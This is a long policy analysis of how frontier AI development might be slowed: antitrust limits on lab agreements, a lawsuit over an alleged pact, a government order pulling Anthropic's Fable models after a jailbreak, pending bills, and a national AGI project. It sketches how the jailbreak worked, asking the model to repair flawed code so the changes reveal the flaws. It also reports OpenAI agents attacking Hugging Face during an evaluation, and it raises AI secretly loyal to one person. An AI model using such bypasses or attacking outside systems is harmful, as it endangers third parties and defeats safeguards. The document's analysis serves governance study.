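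A common test before release is somewhat riskier legally, but courts usually judge shared standards by their effects, and each lab can still try to pass before its rivals and profit from being first. The risk depends largely on who writes the test. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit. Large labs could similarly exclude smaller rivals with a test too expensive for them to take. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models already on the market. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have kept them from going further.

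The labs could also agree that nobody will start a training run above a certain size before next July. This would restrict what they make, and a lab that solved its safety problems in March would get no head start. Such a cap is the most likely of the three agreements to be illegal per se.

Tying the limit to evidence of danger would help a little. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other labs, which stop work on similar models. They resume once the developer has investigated the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares the legal risk of three versions:

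- Each lab decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. The risk is small, but so is the assurance that rivals will stop.
- Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct pact, though one lab's failed test still holds back another lab's product.
- The labs sign a formal agreement with one another. They then risk having a court condemn it without hearing their reasons.

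METR, which already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, could in principle be the common auditor. But the contracts would have to commit the labs, let the auditor check on them and penalise a lab that broke its commitment, and each of those terms would be evidence of an agreement. Courts also generally refuse to enforce contracts that antitrust law forbids, so the labs could not sue one that broke the contract. In the model of the race between two labs, an outside authority made caution worthwhile by fining any lab that raced, whereas antitrust law could fine both labs for jointly holding back.

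OpenAI's charter has a similar problem because it promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it. The promise to stop competing is lawful if OpenAI makes and keeps it alone. But OpenAI would have to agree with the rival on how to assist it, and Felstead thinks the rival's consent could turn the promise into an illegal agreement.

### The waiver and Washington's reply

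Amodei raised the legal problem himself in September, writing that the government didn't need to take part in the labs' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but didn't need an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence".

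These positions are compatible. Altman promised to admit outside evaluators, which a lab can do without anyone's permission. Amodei wanted legal cover for rivals to discuss common limits, where the case for a waiver is much stronger. But a waiver for conversations might not protect any agreement the labs reached in them. The executive branch also has no general power to excuse companies from the Sherman Act. It can decline to sue, but customers and state attorneys general can still sue.

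President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy" and asked why the industry's leaders wanted rules that could bankrupt them. He promised an AI task force and an "AI czar" but gave few details. Congress also seemed unlikely to help. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said "there is no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude.

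David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, asked why the companies needed permission to slow down. According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), his answer was that they could do so without Washington. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026) included a blunter demand that they "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended" so that they can form a cartel.

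Sacks is right about the law if each lab acts alone. But the labs say they are in a race and that a lab that slows down alone mostly loses its place, so the freedom to do so is of limited use to them. Critics can fairly reply that the labs have hardly tried slowing down alone. Anthropic's short waits show that a lab can give up some speed without an agreement, and OpenAI and Google could match them now without breaking any antitrust law.

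### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests on a single claim under section 1 (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They seek treble damages (three times the loss they can prove) and an order ending the alleged agreement.

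According to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the same-day replies from Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as acceptance. They also cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof that they went ahead regardless. If that reasoning succeeds, companies will have a reason not to ask publicly whether their safety plans are legal.

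The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety fears are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down on its own or ask Congress for rules. The Supreme Court has long protected joint appeals to government, so July's petition was probably lawful, but the plaintiffs cite it as evidence that the coordination began months before the essay.

The plaintiffs may have the most difficulty showing that the labs made an agreement. Musk's "Dario is right" endorses an opinion, and none of the public replies sets a limit or a date. Altman's later statement that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" helps them more but also contains no terms. OpenAI's confirmation on 15 September that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks is stronger evidence. The plaintiffs also allege that a working group of company representatives has met regularly since July.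 Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to plead facts that make a conspiracy plausible, so the judge may dismiss the case before the plaintiffs see what that group discussed.

Harm is also difficult to show. Subscription prices haven't risen, so the plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay the same for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They concede that a deal made in September has not yet affected the products on sale. Damages could still be large. If a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5% less, each subscriber would lose $1 a month, or $3 after damages are trebled. For ten million subscribers, the total would be $360 million a year, and each defendant would be liable for the full amount.

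The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court has scheduled the first case conference for 23 December. The judge has not certified a class, and no court has yet decided whether the executives' exchange was an agreement.

### Exemption, guidance or a supervised agreement

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected antitrust experts' answers on whether labs need special protection to slow down together. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought developers had shown they lack the right incentives and that the government should regulate them in advance. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing a slippery slope if labs coordinated without one.

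There was also disagreement about what guidance could allow. One expert objected to any approach that weighs safety against lost competition, arguing that the agencies lack the expertise to do so and that the *Professional Engineers* ruling may forbid it. If the expert is right, guidance could reassure labs that share incident reports but could do little to reassure labs that agree to a training cap.

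Hanley and Rao (2026) are more hostile. Their *Washington Monthly* article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes instead a structure for the labs' safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They have since opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and several respondents have asked for protection for AI safety work. In the meantime, three existing routes offer labs different degrees of legal protection.

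| Route | What the labs get | Who can still sue | A cap on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a described plan | Customers, states and the FTC | Protected only from the department, if it approves |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason, and ordinary instead of treble damages | Anyone who could sue before | Not covered, because the act excludes limits on output |
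| Defense Production Act, section 708 | A defence in federal and state antitrust cases | Anyone, but the defence should defeat the claim if the labs kept to the approved terms | Possible, but untried |

A business review letter would suit a common test or a system for sharing information about incidents, where the labs mostly want reassurance. The research act would help with joint experiments on alignment. Felstead suggests amending it to let labs limit output for a fixed time, subject to review, if the limits demonstrably reduce a risk. The amendment would cover a pause after a failed test but not an open-ended slowdown.

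Section 708 comes closest to the waiver Amodei wants. The president, or an official acting for him, must first find a possible direct threat to national defence or preparedness. Officials can then bring companies together in government-supervised meetings to draft a voluntary agreement. The attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. An approved agreement lasts up to five years, and the government can renew it. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic.

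That agreement was meant to get more goods to people, whereas a training cap would hold goods back, so the labs would be using the law in a new way. The government also could not force a reluctant lab to join. The larger obstacle is political, because the plan depends on a president who has rejected the idea. A law requiring every lab to stop at set thresholds would avoid most of the difficulty, since obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. Several bills now before Congress would let the government block a model.

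### The same pact in Europe

An American waiver would not protect the labs in the European Union, whose competition law applies to foreign companies if their agreement affects the European market. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". An agreement is exempt if it brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. The labs would have to judge for themselves whether theirs qualifies, and would risk a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they were wrong.

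Two earlier cases suggest how the European Commission might judge an agreement among labs to slow down. In 1999 it allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because of the benefit to the environment. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. A shared minimum safety standard resembles the washing machine agreement, since every lab could still exceed it. A cap on training is closer to the diesel cartel, although the labs could at least argue that they were holding back a dangerous technology, while the carmakers held back one that reduces pollution.

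## Government power to block or withdraw a model

In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take its two most capable models offline for almost three weeks. This was the lighter form of national control, in which companies still build AI but the state can test a model, refuse its release, withdraw it or restrict who uses it. Labs run no antitrust risk by obeying such an order, and they face penalties for defying it that no voluntary pact could impose. The administration had no law written for this purpose, so it used export law. Members of Congress have since drafted three bills that would give the power a firmer legal basis.

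### The order against Claude Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos to a few trusted partners for defensive work and sold Fable to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, soon found a way past those safeguards (a jailbreak), and Amazon alerted the administration.

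Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called Amodei on 12 June at Trump's direction, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). David Sacks later said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable and that he had refused, Fortune (2026) reported. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to have a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

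Sacks said Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. But according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), another official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, perhaps within weeks.

If Sacks's condition meant that nobody could jailbreak Fable, Anthropic could not meet it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, agreed. This jailbreak was especially awkward to fix because it essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and repair the flaws. Programmers want a coding model to do this, but anyone who compares the repaired code with the original can see where the weakness was.

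Other models on the market could do the same things. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic is an interested party, but outside security experts made a similar point in an open letter. The best defence of the government is that Fable's safeguards restrict far greater abilities than Haiku has, so a trick that exposed minor flaws in a demonstration might expose serious ones elsewhere. Officials could have tested this by trying the trick on software with flaws that only Mythos had found.

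Officials eventually accepted an imperfect fix. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency (NSA) rejected Anthropic's first changes. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let a group of more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

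The government still has the power it used. On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for labs to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licences. In July a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the government's export-control bureau, how it could make the next lab take part. Kessler answered that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026). Labs that saw Fable become unavailable will probably not regard the scheme as voluntary.

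### Access as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for some export, with immediate effect. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the department had blocked sales of advanced chips to China this way but had never used export law to control access to a model. Rozenshtein found the legal theory at least plausible, while Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical of it. One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but his order covered foreigners of every nationality.

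It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. Anyone who receives a model's weights has the technology, but Fable's weights stayed on servers Anthropic controlled, so a rule about weights would have affected only some of its staff. A single answer might count as an export if it contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. To ban all foreign use on that ground, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were letting such answers through. Otherwise it would have to argue that merely using a model is an export, although the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

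The government's strongest argument is probably distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on huge numbers of another model's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. But the Harvard essay points out that export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that computers run as an export, even though engineers can also reconstruct the source code from it, with difficulty. On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued over the order. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

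### Amodei's comparison with aviation

Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that called for a government power to block dangerous models. It compares frontier AI to aircraft, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. The developer of any model above a set amount of compute would have to let a qualified outside body test the model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government licenses and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. Amodei wanted to confine this power to the four risks and to protect companies from political favouritism.

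Aircraft regulators know fairly well what they are testing for, because engineers can calculate the load a wing must bear and bend one until it breaks. AI developers don't even agree on how to rate a jailbreak, as Anthropic acknowledged after the Fable episode. Anthropic proposed four criteria: how much capability the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it leaves the attacker, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first, since weaker models could do the same. That low score alone might have kept Fable online.

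Aviation also shows how heavily a regulator can depend on the companies it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and the agency grounded the model only after China and the European Union had done so. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty, because the labs employ most of the people who understand frontier models.

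Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, instead criticized a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in October as too weak, saying it would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. The draft would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Amodei's five principles in November were considerably stricter than the draft.

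### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
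| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the labs |
| What can stop a release | The regulator blocks the model as dangerous, without binding federal safety standards | The developer lacks the regulator's approval | The model fails government standards, or the commerce secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous |

The MONITOR Act differs from the others in what happens when the regulator does nothing. An understaffed regulator would delay safe and dangerous models alike if labs had to wait for a licence, but would let both through if it only had the power to block them. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

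A government that can block a model needs a test for how much danger is too much. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, required enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk (U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). A model that promised to cure several diseases could pass that test even if it had a considerable chance of causing disaster. The developer would also collect much of the benefit, while the risk would fall on people everywhere. Fixed standards, as in the SAFE AI Act, are harder to argue around, but somebody has to write them, and they may be out of date by the time they take effect.

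The SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face could seek compensation from the lab. Liability makes the lab pay for some of the harm that racing would otherwise impose on outsiders, and it works even if the regulator misses the danger. It is much weaker against the worst outcomes, since no company could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

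The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Until then the secretary would have something close to the power Lutnick used in June, with few of the standards that should govern it.

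None of the three would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). A lab might have to satisfy several sets of rules, but states could still step in if the federal regulator was reluctant to act.

All three bills would leave the power with the department that shut down Fable, a decision many people suspected had a political motive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recounts that Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied any connection with the June order. But a company can't easily disprove a danger that officials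 won't describe in writing, so a law should at least make officials publish their reasons and let a court review those reasons quickly.

The bills' prospects are uncertain. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and Trump, who has rejected calls for regulation, could veto any of them. But a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

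### Models that stay inside the lab

A ban on release still lets the lab use the model itself. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of the company's own evaluations, so a check at release would have come too late to prevent the attack. A lab that can't sell its best model also has more computing power free to develop the next one with it, which is the step towards recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants to slow down.

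The June order's only effect on internal use was to bar Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein warned that they might include the researchers needed to fix the problem. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. The SAFE AI Act would do this, and CAISI could also make companies set limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on inputs such as compute, and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

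Limits on a lab's internal use of models are much harder to enforce than limits on release, because a release is public. An evaluator would need to know which models are running inside the lab and what they are doing, and OpenAI itself was slow to find that out in July.

### Foreign models and foreign users

In Anthropic's tests of the jailbreak, Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable and wrote the same demonstration of an attack. Kimi K2.7 is made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has released the weights of its Kimi K2 models for anyone to download. An American regulator could stop American companies from offering such a model, but it could not remove copies people have already downloaded.

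Blocking an American model can still give defenders time to repair their software. If the best free Chinese models are six or seven months behind in cyber capabilities, as Z.ai's is, defenders get about that long. The official who wanted Fable locked down while the government hardened its systems therefore had a better argument than Sacks did. But defenders benefit most if they can use the blocked model in the meantime, and the order took Mythos away from them for two weeks.

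Foreign users lost access whether or not they posed any danger. The order even covered staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards before release. When the government first relaxed the controls, it did so for American companies and agencies. R Street Institute argues that the episode gave other countries a reason to build their own AI or find other suppliers, because it showed that Washington could cut them off without warning. Few countries have the compute to compete at the frontier, so most would probably turn to Chinese models, while any that did compete would add another competitor to the AI race.

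### Encryption in the 1990s

In response to the June order, Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, noted that earlier attempts to restrict software exports had generally failed. He gave the example of encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, partly because the NSA wanted to keep reading foreign communications. From 1992 companies could fairly easily get permission to export products with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all. Netscape therefore made two versions of its browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

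In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke the weak version's encryption in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Strong encryption was also leaving the country despite the export rules. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread abroad over the internet soon after its release in 1991, and federal prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. His supporters also printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. By 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so the rules were mostly costing American companies sales. In January 2000 the government let companies export consumer encryption of any strength to most countries after a single review.

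The export controls kept encryption in ordinary products weak for years, which may have been much of what the NSA wanted, but they did little to stop anyone determined to get strong encryption. They also created a security risk within the United States. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites, including American ones, into using the old export-grade keys.

Closed models are far easier to control than encryption was. The mathematics of encryption was public, and protesters printed a working program on T-shirts. Anthropic could switch off its model Fable within hours because users had never had a copy. Fable is also harder for a foreign company to replace than the encryption program PGP was, because it takes a huge number of scarce chips rather than a few good programmers.

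The PGP precedent fits open-weight models much better. Once a developer publishes the weights, copies spread and no later order can recall them. A government would have to stop the developer before publication, and the US government has no authority to do that in China.

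## A single national project to build AGI

In a national project, the government would decide what to build, instead of only blocking models that companies develop. It would bring researchers, chips and model weights into one secured programme and build AGI itself or through contractors under its control. Supporters think only a state can protect AGI from theft and slow its development at the right moment. Critics worry about how the state would use AGI and what rival states would do to stop the project.

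### A forecast, a recommendation and a design

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his book-length essay Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He published the essay in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily in a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, without necessarily being nationalised, and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a prediction, but he also calls it the only sane option. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay, which gave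 him a financial interest in AGI.

In November 2024 the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, made a similar programme its first recommendation. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) proposes a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The executive branch would get authority to sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defense secretary would give the AI supply chain a "DX rating", which requires suppliers to fill its defence orders before all others. The recommendation contains no funding figure and nothing about safety or merging the labs, so Congress could follow it fully and still subsidise a race between them.

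In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make a government project to build AGI less dangerous, but takes no position on whether a government should start one. She says there are four priorities but lists only three: the project should keep assessing how hard it is to align powerful AI, keep open the option of abandoning rapid development, and plan from the start for the world after AGI. She then proposes seven safety features, most of which have a precedent elsewhere.

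| Feature | How it would work | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Staff report at set intervals, after each large increase in compute and whenever a dangerous capability appears | CRITIC, which rushes urgent intelligence to the president |
| Pauses | Any technical employee can halt a training run, and longer halts need senior approval | The cord that stops a Toyota production line |
| Board | Civilian experts hold legal power over new training runs and internal use | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
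| Audit and risk monitoring | One team examines safety practices and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Special inspectors general |
| Intelligence and planning | A separate body tracks rivals and prepares for crises | The Cold War plan for nuclear war |
| Verification | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with a future treaty | A joint US–Soviet experiment in 1988 |
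| Automated research | The board limits what AI researchers may do and how much they may speed up the work | None given |

The rules on pauses are the most demanding. Before training a model, using it internally or giving it new permissions, the technical team would have to show the board that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet fully show this for models much more advanced than today's, so following her rules would delay AGI. Such a delay is hard to reconcile with the commission's programme, whose stated purpose is to race.

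### What the US government has done since

In November 2025 President Trump created the Genesis Mission by an executive order that compares it to the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into a platform for AI-assisted research. The mission is meant to speed up science, and participating AI companies keep their own models. Earlier that year the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which made it a customer of the companies but gave it no control over them.

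Even after the June 2026 order against Fable, the labs remain separate companies with private investors, and each keeps its own model weights. Nobody has pooled their chips or moved their researchers to a secure site. Aschenbrenner's forecast still has time to come true. He expected a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own, to change minds in Washington. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July came fairly close, but the White House has since asked the labs to hire outside auditors rather than to merge.

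A president who wanted a national project might not need a new law to start one. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the government control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept contracts. By directing enough chips to its own project, the government could stop private labs from training frontier models without nationalising them. How far the act's powers extend is contested, especially if Congress or the courts object.

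### What the Manhattan Project took

The US Army took over the atomic bomb programme in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The programme cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, and employed about 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom built or ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost at 0.4% of US GDP, which fits the programme's most expensive year. The same share of today's GDP would be about $125 billion a year, so an AGI project would be far larger if it cost the trillions that Aschenbrenner expects.

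The army also had no domestic competitors to absorb, because no company was building atomic bombs. An AGI project would have to take over an industry that already has customers, shareholders and nearly all the expertise.

Aschenbrenner argues that if a government is going to step in anyway, it should do so early, before spies have stolen everything worth protecting. He points to the slow start of the Manhattan Project. Einstein warned Roosevelt about a possible bomb in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for only $6,000 in research funding. American officials later spent months ignoring a British report that a bomb was feasible, and the full effort didn't begin until December 1941.

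Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, yet only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos on grounds of conscience. A project founded to win a race may continue even after it learns that there is no race. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants to separate the people who track rivals from the people who build AGI, since the builders would have a reason to exaggerate the threat.

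### Security against theft

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is almost enough to justify the project. He expects no private company could protect its weights if Chinese intelligence made stealing them its top priority. A government could vet researchers, monitor them constantly, restrict their freedom to leave and physically guard the data centres. RAND researchers cited by Hastings-Woodhouse also found that companies may be unable to stop a determined state without government help.

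But Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a government could provide strong security to several labs at once or require it by law. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, but it would be a more tempting target and might provoke attacks sooner. If it grew very large, thieves would also have more employees and buildings to exploit. Strict vetting would make the project harder to staff, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a large fraction of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals.

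Most of Congress knew nothing of the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman got a full account only after he became president in April 1945. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. The secrecy was more effective against the people who should have been supervising the project than against its main rival. Aschenbrenner partly accepts this lesson and suggests that the Senate confirm key officials.

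Stolen weights would be more useful than Fuchs's information. The Soviets still needed years to build reactors and produce plutonium, whereas someone who copies a model can run it immediately on chips they already have.

### Racing less, and using the lead

With one project, no American lab would have to fear that another would overtake it. There would also be no antitrust problem, because the work would no longer require agreements between competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse sees another advantage in a single set of thresholds for pausing. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

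Forethought expects a smaller gain. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain separate labs. Rival labs also have some reason to expose one another's mistakes and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible. Above all, the rivalry with China would remain. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of teams that don't know their own or each other's capabilities, enmity between teams lowers safety as much as the number of teams does. Cutting five teams to two would not improve safety if the remaining two were two and a half times as hostile, and two national projects might well be.

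Supporters also hope that pooled chips would give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to pause for safety work. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, a lab that absorbed two others of its own size would triple its compute and could start a run of any given size about nine and a half months sooner. A six-month lead over China would grow to more than fifteen months. If China merged three equal labs of its own, however, it would gain the same nine and a half months, and the lead would return to six months. China might be slower to do this, or lack the chips to benefit much. But bureaucracy might slow the American project, and a single theft of model weights could eliminate the lead.

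Even with a secure lead, a national project might not slow down for safety. Aschenbrenner imagines the project delaying a training run by three months because its alignment tests look ambiguous. Forethought suspects this would be politically difficult if the government had set up the project to beat China. Public fear of a rival can also lead leaders to accept more risk. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI.

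The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, when US intelligence thought 1953 the most likely date. Historians usually credit spies with saving the Soviets a year or two. An AGI project with a lead of only a few months could not rely on intelligence that is wrong by four years to decide whether it had time to pause. The monopoly also gave the United States less power than one might expect. It didn't persuade the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan for international control, or deter it from blockading Berlin in 1948. Exclusive possession of a powerful technology doesn't guarantee dominance, though superintelligence could be more decisive than a small stock of bombs, particularly if it can quickly invent further weapons.

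### Britain and the Act of 1946

Aschenbrenner wants Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies to join the project. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. They promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. British scientists then went to Los Alamos, and in 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue the collaboration after the war.

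The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most American nuclear cooperation with Britain by severely restricting the sharing of nuclear information with other countries, including Britain. The Quebec Agreement was still secret, so most members of Congress did not know they were breaking a promise. Brien McMahon, the senator behind the act, later told Churchill that there would have been no act if Congress had seen the agreement. Britain decided in 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. The United States did not restore close cooperation until 1958.

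An ally that contributes researchers or chipmaking equipment to an American AGI project could be shut out in the same way once the project succeeds, and might then build its own. A published treaty would protect the ally better than a private understanding between leaders. Some plans for jointly owned international projects, such as the one in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), go further and give the partners physical means of shutting down the data centres.

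Supporters can also take some encouragement from the same act. It transferred control of the bomb from the army to a civilian commission, which a joint committee of Congress supervised. A democracy can bring a secret programme under control, although the United States did so only after it had built the bomb and used it twice.

### The danger of a coup

Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have the most capable AI and no competitive pressure to sell it, so everyone else might have only much weaker models. Few independent experts would be able to discover if somebody had trained the AI to be secretly loyal to one person. The project would also work closely with the president, which would remove another independent centre of power. A small group could use these advantages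 to take over the country, perhaps permanently.

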